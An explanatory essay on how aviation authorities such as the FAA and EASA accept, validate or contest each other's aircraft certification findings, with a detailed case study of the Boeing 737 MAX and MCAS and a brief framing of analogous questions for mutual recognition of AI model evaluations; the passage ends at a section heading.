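# How aviation authorities accept, contest and repeat each other's safety findings, and what this implies for AI evaluations

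## How an aircraft is certified and why other countries decide again

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government authority decides whether a design is safe enough to build and fly. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. EASA took over the work from national authorities in 2003. When the authority finds that an aircraft, engine or propeller design meets its safety requirements, it issues a type certificate.

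Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in many countries, but a type certificate has legal force only in the jurisdiction of the authority that issued it. The authority of each importing country therefore has to decide how far to rely on the original approval. The authority that first approves a design is called the certificating authority, and the importing country's authority is called the validating authority. Giving legal effect to another authority's finding is called recognition.

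### From application to type certificate

When a US manufacturer applies to the FAA to certify a new regional jet, the FAA first sets the certification basis, the exact set of requirements the design must meet. Most of it comes from the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application, plus standards for noise, fuel venting and exhaust emissions. The rest is specific to the jet. According to the FAA's *Type Validation and Post-Type Validation Procedures* (2005), the basis also includes any exemptions from a rule, any findings that the manufacturer has reached an equivalent level of safety by other means, and any special conditions. A special condition is a requirement the authority writes for one design because the existing rules do not cover a novel feature.

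The manufacturer then has to show that the jet meets each item. The outline of this stage comes from Annex 8, the airworthiness standards attached to the 1944 international treaty on civil aviation. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Airworthiness of Aircraft Part 2* (2019) reproduces these standards with local additions. Drawings, specifications and reports must define the design, and the aircraft must undergo whatever inspections, ground tests and flight tests the authority thinks necessary. For the wing, engineers work out the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, and multiply it by a factor of safety to get the ultimate load. With the usual factor of 1.5, a wing expected to carry at most 100 tonnes in service has to be strong enough for 150.

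For each requirement, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA calls this a compliance determination, and a large aircraft needs a great many of them. When they are complete, the authority makes its overall finding and issues the type certificate. But even if the aircraft meets every written rule, Annex 8 requires the authority to withhold approval if it knows or suspects that the aircraft has dangerous features the rules don't guard against. Two competent authorities can judge this differently.

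Authorities rarely have enough engineers to make all these determinations, so they delegate some to approved people or companies, often the manufacturer's own staff. The FAA appoints individual engineers as designated representatives, while some other countries approve the manufacturer's design organisation as a whole. An importing country that relies on a foreign type certificate therefore relies on both the foreign authority and its delegates, neither of which it chose. In 2005 the FAA explicitly accepted that a foreign authority it asked to check a product against US requirements could pass the work to its own delegated organisations. This indirect reliance became important with the Boeing 737 MAX.

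### Countries of design, registration and operation

The type certificate covers the design. Each jet that leaves the factory also needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which shows that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. This certificate may well come from a different country than the type certificate.

Say an airline in Fiji buys one of the jets. The United States remains the state of design because it has jurisdiction over the company that holds the type certificate. Fiji becomes the state of registry, the country where the aircraft is registered, and issues the certificate of airworthiness. If the owner leases the jet, with or without a crew, to an airline in another country, that country is the state of the operator. That country may be much better able than Fiji to inspect an aircraft that is seldom in Fiji. Since 20 June 1997, an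 amendment to the 1944 treaty, Article 83 *bis*, has let the state of registry transfer some of its duties to the state of the operator by agreement, if both have ratified the amendment.

Cracks and faults that no test revealed appear after aircraft enter service, and an authority can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The state of design must send such mandatory information to the states of registry for as long as the aircraft flies. *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (1988), an earlier edition of Annex 8 from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, dates the first provisions on passing on this information to 1974 and the specific duties of the state of design to 1994.

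The state of registry is responsible for the safety of every aircraft on its register, wherever it was designed. This is probably the best practical reason for a country to examine a foreign design itself, because it will have to judge later faults, repairs and modifications, and it cannot do that well for an aircraft it has never studied. The FAA told its engineers in 2005 that they had to learn enough about an imported product during validation to carry out these duties.

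A country's resources limit how much it can review. Fiji has no aircraft industry, and its Civil Aviation Authority aims to accept the original approval "as far as possible", while reserving the right to review any aircraft as it sees fit. It also wants to know what design support will be available after approval. Citing limited resources, it normally accepts a major modification only if the state of design has already approved the design.

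### What Article 33 obliges a country to recognise

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed at Chicago on 7 December 1944, requires member states to recognise some of each other's certificates. Article 33, headed "Recognition of certificates and licenses" in ICAO's edition, *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), covers certificates of airworthiness and crew licences that the state of registry has issued or rendered valid. Member states must recognise them if the underlying requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" adopted under the Convention.

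Type certificates are not on that list. The duty concerns the certificate of an individual aircraft, and only one that comes from the country where the aircraft is registered. If the Fijian jet flies to Sydney, Australia must honour Fiji's certificate. If an Australian airline buys the jet and moves it to the Australian register, Australia becomes the state of registry, and Article 31 requires it to issue a certificate of airworthiness or validate another country's. Annex 8 allows the new state of registry to treat the old certificate as evidence, in whole or in part, but does not require it to.

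The ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body, settled its present policy on minimum standards on 15 March 1972. According to ICAO, the standards define the level of airworthiness at which states must recognise each other's certificates for flights into or over their territory, which protects other aircraft and people and property on the ground. The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022) describes the standards in essentially the same way. States still certify aircraft under national codes, which contain as much detail as each state considers necessary. Each state may write its own code or adopt another's.

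The international minimum is broad partly because ICAO's attempts to make it precise failed. The organisation's first airworthiness standards, adopted in 1949, provided for certification in common ICAO categories. States could not agree on the performance standards, so the Council asked them not to certify in the main category for the time being, and in 1956 it dropped the idea. ICAO replaced the categories with broad objectives and detailed worked examples, and a national code appreciably weaker than an example counted as a violation. This made the examples nearly compulsory and therefore slow to write. By 1970 most of them still dated from 1957 and fitted only the aeroplanes of that time. The 1972 policy abolished them and moved the detail into non-binding guidance.

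Under Annex 8, a state other than the state of design must base its own type certificate on "satisfactory evidence" that the type meets the appropriate airworthiness requirements. Satisfactory evidence is defined as whatever documents or activities the state accepts as sufficient. A country can therefore comply by treating the foreign certificate as all the evidence it needs, by asking for test reports, or by flying the aircraft itself.

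ICAO (2011) read Article 33 more broadly in a circular on airworthiness codes, describing it as a way to ease international flights and the import, export and leasing of aircraft, and placing the burden of recognition on the state of registry. Article 40 gives this reading some support. It lets a state decide whether to import an aircraft that fell short of an international standard when it was certified, which might suggest that states have less discretion over aircraft that met the standards. Even so, states would be recognising a certificate of airworthiness, and neither article makes one country's approval of a design count as another's.

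### Bilateral agreements and the Certification Management Team

If the treaty does not cover type certificates, a manufacturer could in principle face a full certification programme in every market. Governments addressed this through bilateral agreements. The FAA's *Bilateral Airworthiness Agreements* (1982) listed 24 then in force with the United States and described their purpose as sparing manufacturers from repeating tests and analysis for each importing country. The two governments concluded each one as an executive agreement by exchanging diplomatic notes. The agreement with Australia, for example, consists of notes dated 24 December 1974 and 11 June 1975.

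The agreement's central clause obliges the importing state to give the exporting authority's certification "the same validity" as one made by its own authority. Several other clauses limit that obligation. The importing state may add any requirements it finds necessary to reach the level of safety it demands of its own products, including special conditions for novel features. If the two sides interpret a rule differently, the interpretation of the country that issued the rule prevails. Either side can end the agreement on 60 days' notice for any reason, including a loss of confidence in the other's certification.

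US law requires the head of the FAA to find that a design meets US standards, and a diplomatic agreement cannot remove that duty. Under a bilateral agreement, the foreign certification instead counts as competent evidence for the US finding. The resulting US type certificate has the same legal standing as one for a domestic design. This arrangement depends on the foreign authority being reliable, so before an agreement the FAA assessed the authority's technical competence and legal powers, along with the state of the country's aircraft industry.

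From the start, US manufacturers could export to countries that had no agreement with the United States, and many did, but the FAA could validate foreign products only under a bilateral agreement. Countries therefore tended to seek an agreement when they had aircraft to sell to Americans, and the FAA did not encourage requests from other countries. Later agreements added detailed implementation procedures, and the current US–EU procedures took effect on 10 June 2025.

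Bilateral agreements do not keep several authorities aligned with one another. The certification heads of the FAA, EASA, Transport Canada Civil Aviation and Brazil's Agência Nacional de Aviação Civil (ANAC) met in Washington in September 2014, according to the Certification Management Team's *Terms of Reference* (2020). These are the home authorities of Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer, respectively. On 16 September 2015, the four authorities signed the charter of the Certification Management Team, through which they jointly manage common questions of certification policy, bilateral agreements, manufacturing and continued airworthiness.

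The team does not replace national decisions, but its members want to repeat fewer of each other's. In October 2024 they renewed their strategy for 2025 to 2030. According to Transport Canada's *Joint Sectorial Committee on Certification Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap (BER)*, the aim is to build enough confidence, and match checks to risk, so that each authority can accept the certificating authority's findings. At a 2025 conference, regulators from the four authorities discussed efficient validation, and EASA (2025) recorded talk of a "roadmap to acceptance of each other's certificates", which implies that they had not yet reached that aim.

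### What "autonomous" covers

Aircraft can be autonomous to different degrees, and ordinary airliners are already partly automated. An autopilot holds a course, and other automatic functions, including the one at the centre of the 737 MAX accidents, move the aircraft's control surfaces without a command from the pilot. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* reports that the FAA and EASA agreed at their June 2026 conference to speed up the introduction of automated flight decks.

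A remotely piloted aircraft has nobody on board. Its pilot sits in a remote station and controls it over a data link. If the link degrades for longer than a set decision time, the pilot can no longer actively manage the flight, and the aircraft has to fly without the pilot's control. Annex 8 only recently began to cover these aircraft and their remote pilot stations, which can have their own certificates. The provisions apply to type certificate applications from 26 November 2026 onward. Aircraft that fly with no pilot anywhere, and systems that learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, are further still from conventional aircraft.

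An authority that receives a foreign finding can accept it, contest it or repeat the work. Accepting a finding means giving it legal effect with little or no examination. Contesting it means disputing it openly, and the authority may refuse recognition until the design changes. Repeating the work means redoing some of the tests or analysis. An authority can do all three with a single aircraft. For example, it might accept the findings on the structure, re-examine the flight controls and object to one of those controls.

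Governments have begun to face the same choice with AI. Several now run or commission model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. Could they recognise each other's evaluations as aviation authorities recognise each other's certificates? If they did, would the strict regulators or the lenient ones set the standard for everyone else?

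## Acceptance and validation: three levels of reliance on a foreign finding

The United States and the European Union rely on each other's aircraft approvals under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7 took effect on 18 November 2023, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, and an amendment followed on 10 June 2025. For a Boeing, the FAA is the certificating authority and EASA the validating authority, and for an Airbus the roles are reversed.

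Like the older bilateral agreements, the procedures oblige the importing authority to give the other's certification the same validity as its own. An Airbus must still meet US requirements as well as European ones to enter the United States. EASA checks the design against both, and when it recommends a finding that the design meets a US rule, the FAA must treat that recommendation as its own finding. The FAA does the same for a Boeing under European rules. One authority can therefore check most of both sets of requirements, so the other can concentrate on the subjects that concern it most.

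How much the importing authority does depends on which of three procedures applies.

| The importing authority | Acceptance | Streamlined validation | Technical validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| receives an application | No | Yes | Yes |
| issues its own approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| reviews the engineering | No | No | Selected parts, if it chooses |
| has this long to finish | Not applicable | 15 working days for a design change, 20 for a type certificate | Depends on the agreed work |

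### Approval without technical review

Acceptance mostly covers small or routine approvals. The company applies only to its own authority, and the approval then counts in the other market too. Design changes qualify if they are minor, with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Repair designs qualify on certain conditions, and so does equipment, such as seats and radios, for which the authorities publish minimum performance standards. The approval of a radio does not cover installing it in a particular cockpit. EASA accepts US-approved replacement parts from companies other than the original manufacturer, with extra conditions for critical parts. Each authority also accepts the other's approval of the reports that set out scheduled maintenance for an aircraft type.

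A major change can also qualify if it meets none of the ten criteria for closer attention and requires no new or revised certificate or data sheet. The certificating authority then approves the change against both authorities' requirements, and the importing authority sees the data only if it asks.

Much of the 2025 amendment deals with paperwork for parts. US repair stations with EASA approval used to need an FAA release form for new parts they fitted in components bound for Europe, a stricter rule than either authority applied at home. After industry associations asked for a change, FAA and EASA agreed to accept other records that trace a part to its approved manufacturer and show that it conforms to the design. Life-limited parts and certain critical parts still need the form. The amendment also helps Europeans who buy used light aircraft from the United States with modifications whose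 designers cannot or will not seek European approval. EASA can now approve some of these modifications for the individual aircraft after checking the documents and looking for known safety problems.

In streamlined validation, the importing authority issues its own certificate without examining the engineering. The certificating authority sends it a description of the product, the original certificate, the relevant manuals and a statement that the design meets the importing authority's requirements. The importing authority checks that the file is complete and that the statement refers to the right certification basis. It needs the file partly because it will have to issue safety information and address crew training once the product is in service.

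### Basic or Non-Basic: the certificating authority decides

Streamlined validation is open only to applications in a category called Basic. Non-Basic applications go through technical validation. Every application to validate a new type certificate is Non-Basic, except for piston engines and propellers. These are Basic unless either authority's certification basis includes a new exemption, special condition or finding of equivalent safety. A major change to an approved design is Non-Basic if it meets at least one of ten criteria:

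1. It affects a safety emphasis item, a subject that the importing authority has listed in advance as one it may examine itself.
2. It brings a new or amended exemption, special condition or finding of equivalent safety into either authority's certification basis.
3. The certificating authority has classified it as "significant", a formal category for changes so extensive that newer rules normally apply to the changed product.
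4. It affects an airworthiness directive that the importing authority issued on its own initiative or as the authority of the state of design.
5. It involves a method of showing compliance that differs from those the two authorities have already agreed.
6. It uses technology that is new to the importing authority.
7. It uses existing technology in a way that calls the principles behind that technology into question.
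8. It affects noise or emissions in specified ways, for example by requiring new engine emissions tests.
9. It has an appreciable effect on EASA's operational suitability data, which cover matters such as pilot training and the equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs.
10. The certificating authority designates it Non-Basic for any other reason.

Notes to the criteria discourage the importing authority from reading them broadly. Technology counts as new only if it is new to the authority as a whole, so a team that has never seen it must first check whether colleagues have. Putting a familiar technology on a product line for the first time does not automatically make it novel. An unfamiliar method of showing compliance is a reason to tell the importing authority about a project, but not always a reason for that authority to review the test reports.

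The applicant proposes a classification, the certificating authority checks it against these criteria, and the validating authority must accept the result. If the validating authority has doubts, it can mark the file for a later audit, but it must still process the application as classified. For a Basic project, it may review the classification only after issuing its own approval.

This arrangement saves time because the validating authority doesn't have to study every application in order to sort it. It also makes that authority depend on the certificating authority's judgement before any technical question comes up. Some of the criteria are hard for an outsider to apply. For example, to decide whether a technology is new to EASA, an FAA engineer has to know what EASA has seen before. The tenth criterion lets the certificating authority send extra projects for review at its discretion, but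 the validating authority has no equivalent power to call them in. A validating authority can hardly examine something that nobody has flagged to it, which became a central issue with MCAS, the automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

### Safety emphasis items and significant standards differences

The importing authority influences the sorting mainly through the lists of safety emphasis items it publishes, one for each class of product. It can list an item for any of four reasons. It may have a new or different rule that requires engineering judgement and that one side has little experience with. The two authorities may interpret a rule differently enough to affect safety. An analysis of safety data may point to the subject. Or the importing authority may be acting on a known safety problem.

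Many of the entries are differences in interpretation. For example, US and European rules on showing pilots the position of the flaps and similar devices are identical, but EASA (2025) records in its list for large aeroplanes that a difference in interpretation emerged after an accident investigation. The FAA accepts the position of the cockpit lever as the indication. EASA wants feedback from the device itself, because the lever shows only what the pilot has commanded.

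The list the FAA issued on 9 May 2025 for European airliners has similar cases. US rules call for certain exit signs to be "self illuminated", and the FAA takes this to mean that the energy source must be inside the sign. EASA has allowed photoluminescent signs, which glow after absorbing light from elsewhere, because it considers them equally safe. The two also disagree about large glass installations in the cabin. EASA allows some glass particles to fly off in the required impact tests, but the FAA allows none.

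A significant standards difference is a gap between the rules. It exists when a design that meets the certificating authority's rule would need a design change, a new manual entry, another test or an operating limit to meet the importing authority's rule. Neither code is always stricter. EASA, for instance, has requirements on nose-wheel steering and towing that have no US equivalent. The importing authority identifies these differences by comparing the two codes rule by rule, and has to update the comparison whenever either side amends its code.

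The certificating authority checks most of these differences itself. FAA engineers are expected to understand most of the points on which European rules require more, and EASA fully trusts them to decide whether a Boeing complies. Only a difference that is unfamiliar, important and a matter of judgement should become a safety emphasis item.

Both authorities want the lists to shrink. They can put an item in a second part of the list, where it no longer makes a project Non-Basic as long as the applicant uses an agreed method of showing compliance. But new rules can also add items. After the FAA rewrote its system safety rules, it deleted four items on flight controls and structures. It also added one on system safety assessments because it had little experience with the new rules. Agreeing on a rule's text does not immediately give an authority confidence in how the other will apply it.

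### Technical validation and disputes

In technical validation, the importing authority can choose whether to examine parts of the design. It acknowledges the application within 10 working days and, within 30 working days, asks for anything missing. If the importing authority is satisfied after reading the application, it can ask the certificating authority for a statement of compliance and issue its own certificate.

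Otherwise the importing authority's engineers write a work plan that sets out its certification basis and the areas it will examine, which must fall within the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. For everything else, the certificating authority finds compliance with the importing authority's rules on its behalf. If the plan goes beyond the criteria, the certificating authority is supposed to challenge it. Managers at the importing authority approve the first version and any later one that expands their authority's involvement.

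The engineers settle the plan through technical familiarisation, in which the manufacturer explains the design and how it intends to show compliance. If they also want to read the test reports or attend the tests, they need a written justification and management approval. The justification is normally that a criterion raises an issue new to the authority, or that a similar design has had an accident or incident. Pilots from the importing authority typically fly a new type. They must not use these flights to repeat the other authority's findings, but they can look for late problems, work out training needs and get to know an aircraft that will soon be on their own country's register.

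A manufacturer can apply for validation once the first certification is finished or well advanced, but the importing authority's requirements may then force changes to a completed design. The manufacturer can also pursue both at once, which lets the authorities divide the checks, write joint papers on difficult issues or even agree on a single certification basis. Either way, when the work plan is complete, the certificating authority states that the design meets the importing authority's requirements, and the importing authority issues its certificate.

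Authorities rely less on each other in two areas. For noise and emissions tests on a new type, the importing authority normally reviews and approves the test plans, sends its own staff or designees to watch the tests, and approves the reports, unless it has authorised the other authority to make the findings. EASA also evaluates US manufacturers' operational suitability data itself, except for the equipment list, because EASA and the FAA have not yet agreed how to validate the rest.

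When the two project managers disagree, the issue goes up the management chain at both authorities. If nobody can resolve it, it goes to the Certification Oversight Board, which consists of managers from both authorities. The Board can deal with the issue itself or pass it to a specialist group under the Certification Management Team. Disputes over the meaning of a rule should be short because, as under the older agreements, the authority that issued the rule decides what it means. The harder disputes are probably about whether the evidence satisfies the rule, or whether the importing authority is entitled to ask for that evidence.

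### Four invented cases

Suppose a baggage loader dents the fuselage of an American airline's Boeing at Frankfurt, and an EASA-approved German design organisation designs the repair. Although the FAA certificated the aircraft, it accepts the design without an application, and nobody has to show that the repair meets the US certification basis. However, if an FAA airworthiness directive applies to that area of the fuselage, the FAA accepts the repair only if the directive allows for European approvals. Acceptance also does not cover a repair that needs newly produced parts amounting to a design change, although the repairer may make parts for that one aircraft.

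In the second case, an Austrian company designs a conventional piston engine, and neither EASA nor the FAA needs a new special condition, exemption or finding of equivalent safety. EASA certificates the engine, classifies the application as Basic and states that the engine meets US requirements. Once the FAA has a complete application, it has 20 working days to issue a US type certificate, and its engineers are not involved. If EASA had to write a new special condition for an unusual feature of the engine, the application would be Non-Basic, and the FAA could examine that feature.

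In the third case, an American company replaces the knobs and buttons in an existing airliner's cockpit with a touch screen and wants to sell the modification in Europe. Touch screens that replace physical controls are on EASA's list, so the FAA has to classify the project as Non-Basic. EASA may want to look at pilots' workload, how much attention the screen demands and the chance of an accidental touch. The FAA checks that whatever the work plan leaves out complies with European rules.

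A European company selling a similar screen in the United States could avoid technical review by the FAA. The FAA moved touch screens to the second part of its list in October 2023. If the company uses the FAA's listed method of compliance and the change meets none of the other criteria, EASA can classify the project as Basic. The FAA must then issue its approval within 15 working days. Two authorities that recognise each other as competent can therefore rely on each other to different degrees on the same subject.

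Finally, a European manufacturer develops a new airliner and applies to EASA and the FAA at the same time. The project is Non-Basic because the aircraft is a new type. The FAA's work plan might cover the electronic flight controls, the evacuation demonstration and the assessments under its new system safety rules. It would very likely cover human factors, meaning how pilots interact with the aircraft's systems. US law requires the FAA to review the assumptions about pilots in manufacturers' safety assessments, which limits how far it can rely on EASA here. EASA checks the rest against both codes, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the FAA issues its certificate after EASA confirms that the design meets US requirements.

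### Recognising a finding, a standard or a system

An authority can recognise a finding, a standard or a whole certification system. Recognising a finding means treating a particular conclusion, such as "this wing meets this rule", as valid. Recognising a standard means accepting the other authority's rule in place of one's own. Recognising a system means trusting the other authority's staff, delegates and procedures to reach sound conclusions in general, including many that the importing authority will never read. The distinction matters for AI evaluations too, since a government can believe another's test result and still think the test was too easy.

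Under the US–EU procedures, the authorities recognise each other's findings at all three levels of reliance. Even in technical validation, the importing authority adopts the other authority's findings on everything outside the work plan.

The two authorities also explicitly recognise each other's systems. EASA recognises the FAA's use of designees, and the FAA recognises EASA's approval of design and production organisations. This recognition extends to minor repairs. EASA requires an approval for every repair design, but in the United States a minor repair can be based on data that a maintenance organisation has judged acceptable. EASA accepts these repairs under certain conditions, even though no US official may have looked at the design. Because each authority relies so heavily on the other's system, each has to report significant changes in its own laws, organisation, standards or delegation.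 The other can then ask for a meeting on whether to amend the procedures.

Recognition of standards is more limited. A European airliner has to meet the US certification basis, but at least in streamlined validation, meeting the European code satisfies much of it. The certificating authority can state that a design meets its own airworthiness rules plus the importing authority's significant differences, special conditions and other additions. Where there is no significant difference, meeting the European rule is enough. The importing authority therefore recognizes the foreign standard rule by rule, after comparing the two codes.

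The procedures go further for repairs, parts and equipment. The FAA does not require EASA-approved repairs to meet the US certification basis. Each authority accepts equipment that the other has approved to its own published standard. Standard parts such as bolts and bearings need no finding from an authority, only the manufacturer's certificate that they conform to a recognised industry or government specification. The authorities have been more cautious about whole aircraft. The closest they have come to such acceptance is a simplified process for low-risk light aircraft, which still requires compliance with both certification bases. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, sets out this process.

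### The EU's procedures with Canada and Brazil

The EU has similar agreements with Canada and Brazil, the other two members of the Certification Management Team. Bentley (2026), writing for the training company Sofema Aviation Services, says the written procedures are nearly identical to those with the United States but are applied differently. According to Bentley, EASA relies most readily on Transport Canada, whose rules have long been similar to its own, and looks closely only at novel features. EASA used to examine Brazilian findings more closely than American or Canadian ones, but the latest revision of the EU–Brazil procedures gave ANAC much the same standing. Bentley gives no figures and wrongly says that EASA decides whether a project is Basic, so the ranking is best read as a practitioner's impression.

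Brazil's safety emphasis list shows how much the authorities borrow from one another. ANAC includes several subjects also on the US and European lists, such as landing on water and unusual materials. It accepts EASA's requirement for the loads from rapid rudder reversals, and it accepts methods from FAA policy statements for the plates that attach some seats to the cabin floor.

According to Bentley, EASA now relies on the first authority least for Boeing's new aircraft. Before the 737 MAX accidents, EASA was moving towards very little involvement in FAA-certificated projects. It has since gone back to examining flight controls, avionics and human factors much more closely on programmes such as the 777X.

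## How an unsafe finding passed between authorities: the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of the Boeing 737, and EASA validated it the same month. The design included an automatic function that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. EASA had worked under the agreed procedures for relying on the FAA, so the case tests how those procedures work when the first authority's finding is wrong.

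### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 first flew in 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Boeing launched it in 2011 to carry larger, more efficient engines. With these engines, the aircraft tended to pitch up further when it flew slowly with its nose already high. This can lead to a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Airworthiness rules require a margin of stability in these conditions.

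Boeing met the requirement with software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) runs in the flight control computer and moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilot. The danger came from MCAS activating at the wrong time. EASA later flew the aircraft with and without MCAS. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, but it stays stable and can land safely if MCAS is not working.

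MCAS relied on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The 737 measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one vane at a time. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, the software reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and trimmed the nose down. It could do so again after the pilots had corrected the trim.

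Boeing had classified unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators of the first crash noted that this allowed a less rigorous analysis. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption, taken from the FAA's own guidance, that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would trim them away immediately. Boeing did not expect them to face a false stall warning and several other alerts at the same time.

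### What Europe examined from 2012 to 2017

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012. The new engine installation made the project "significant", so newer rules applied to much of the aircraft, while older rules still applied to other parts. EASA describes working out this mix of rules as a major challenge.

EASA then concentrated on the main new features brought to its attention, requirements that were hard to meet in a new way, and differences between US and European rules. It looked closely at the engine installation, the new cockpit displays and the spoilers, wing panels that Boeing had switched from mechanical to electrical control. It also examined cybersecurity, tyre failures, the rules on electrical wiring and how pilots handle unreliable airspeed readings.

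MCAS was missing from this list. EASA says nobody had adequately highlighted it as novel or critical. The word "adequately" suggests that MCAS appeared somewhere in the material but was not marked as important. EASA has an interest in explaining its omission this way, but an international panel that studied the FAA's files found much the same in the US, where MCAS had never been singled out for scrutiny of how pilots would cope with it.

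The omission then carried over to the next model, the longer 737-9. EASA's validation of it ran in parallel and drew on the work for the first version, the 737-8. The FAA approved the 737-9 in February 2018, and EASA followed in October, the month of the first crash.

### Two crashes and the groundings of March 2019

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737-8 flew from Denpasar with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings. The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After three automatic nose-down movements, the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric trim and landed safely. The next day the same aircraft left Jakarta with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

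On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to add flight manual procedures for a stabiliser that moves without a command. EASA endorsed the directive and published it the same day. In doing so, it accepted a second weak judgement from the FAA, that pilots with the right checklist could manage the fault until Boeing changed the software.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly after lift-off the left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands. According to the preliminary accident report, the crew carried out the stabiliser checklist and switched off the electric trim, then found that the manual trim wheel was not working. The aircraft crashed after about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

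Authorities now had to decide whether to keep relying on the FAA. On 11 March the FAA told other countries that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, the sensor signal and pilot training, and let the aircraft keep flying. The same day, China's Civil Aviation Administration ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the 737-8, pointing out that two newly delivered aircraft of that type had crashed soon after take-off.

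EASA suspended the 737-8 and 737-9 on 12 March, citing technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Its order also covered foreign airlines flying into, out of or within the EU. That evening the FAA said it had found no systemic performance problem and had no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March, citing new satellite tracking data in which the Ethiopian flight path resembled Lion Air's. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day. It cited refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

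These authorities mostly had the same limited evidence but set different thresholds for acting on it. For China and the EU, two similar crashes were enough. The FAA wanted evidence of a physical link between the crashes, which is a reasonable requirement for establishing a cause but too strict for deciding whether the aircraft should carry passengers in the meantime. Normally the state of design warns other countries of a danger, but here the importing countries acted first, using their powers over their own registers and airspace.

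### What the Joint Authorities Technical Review found

The FAA invited other authorities to examine its work in a Joint Authorities Technical Review. The review had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Canada, Brazil and the EU. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led it. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX.

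The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the original certification of the flight controls and had no role in deciding when the aircraft could return to service. It met for four weeks in total between May and September 2019, and spent two of them studying Boeing's compliance documents. US export controls and the confidentiality of accident investigations limited what it could see. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), contains 12 main recommendations, which compile members' views and did not need a consensus. The findings come from the whole team and carry more weight.

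MCAS looked unimportant for several reasons. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments to reflect this change, and the new version's effect on pilots' workload went unnoticed. No single document treated MCAS as a complete function, so a reader would have had to piece together a description from several documents. Information on MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about the system.

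#### Delegation

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of its approvals and findings of compliance on the MAX to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the authority stayed engaged and supervised it well.

The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed work on it was adequate. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had to make the findings that the agency had not delegated and also supervise the company's delegates. The panel concluded that a shortage of resources may have left too few specialists on the project, and that some of the engineers had limited experience of its key technologies. It also heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were making decisions for the FAA. It recommended a review of staffing and said these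 employees should be able to contact FAA engineers directly without fear of punishment.

As the importing authority, EASA depended on what the FAA highlighted, the FAA depended on Boeing's delegates, and the delegates worked from safety assessments that Boeing had not kept up to date. Each step was a sensible way to save effort, but nothing made an early error easier to see along the way, because each party received a shorter and more finished account than the one before. The FAA's approval indicated to EASA that the work was complete, but gave it no separate reason to believe that anybody outside Boeing had examined MCAS.

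#### Changed products

The panel's recommendations on changed products concern the rules themselves. When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, the Changed Product Rule applies newer requirements to the parts that change or are affected by the change, subject to exceptions. The other parts can stay under older requirements. The MAX had to meet a mix of requirements, the oldest dating from 1967 and the newest from after Boeing's 2012 application.

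The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The vanes and the system that reads them were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they counted as unchanged and unaffected even though MCAS depended on them entirely. The rule required an assessment of how a change affects the rest of the aircraft, but not of how the rest of the aircraft could affect the change. Members recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the assessment, and assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

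They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards, because none existed. The 737's alerting system, for example, consists of simple, independent warnings based on the early 737. EASA concluded that the latest standard would have led Boeing to fit a modern centralised system. In both accidents the crews had to interpret several alerts at once.

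The FAA and other authorities have harmonised their approach to changed products. This normally helps recognition, because an importing authority has fewer differences to check. It probably hurt in this case, because a European engineer applying the common approach would have drawn the boundary of the change around MCAS in about the same place as an American. A second authority is most useful when it asks different questions, and harmonised rules make it less likely to do so.

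The panel wrote in its covering letter that meeting every applicable requirement does not guarantee safety when systems interact in ways the rules do not anticipate. The duty in Annex 8 to withhold approval from a suspect design did not help with MCAS, because the officials responsible did not know enough to suspect a problem.

### Europe's four conditions

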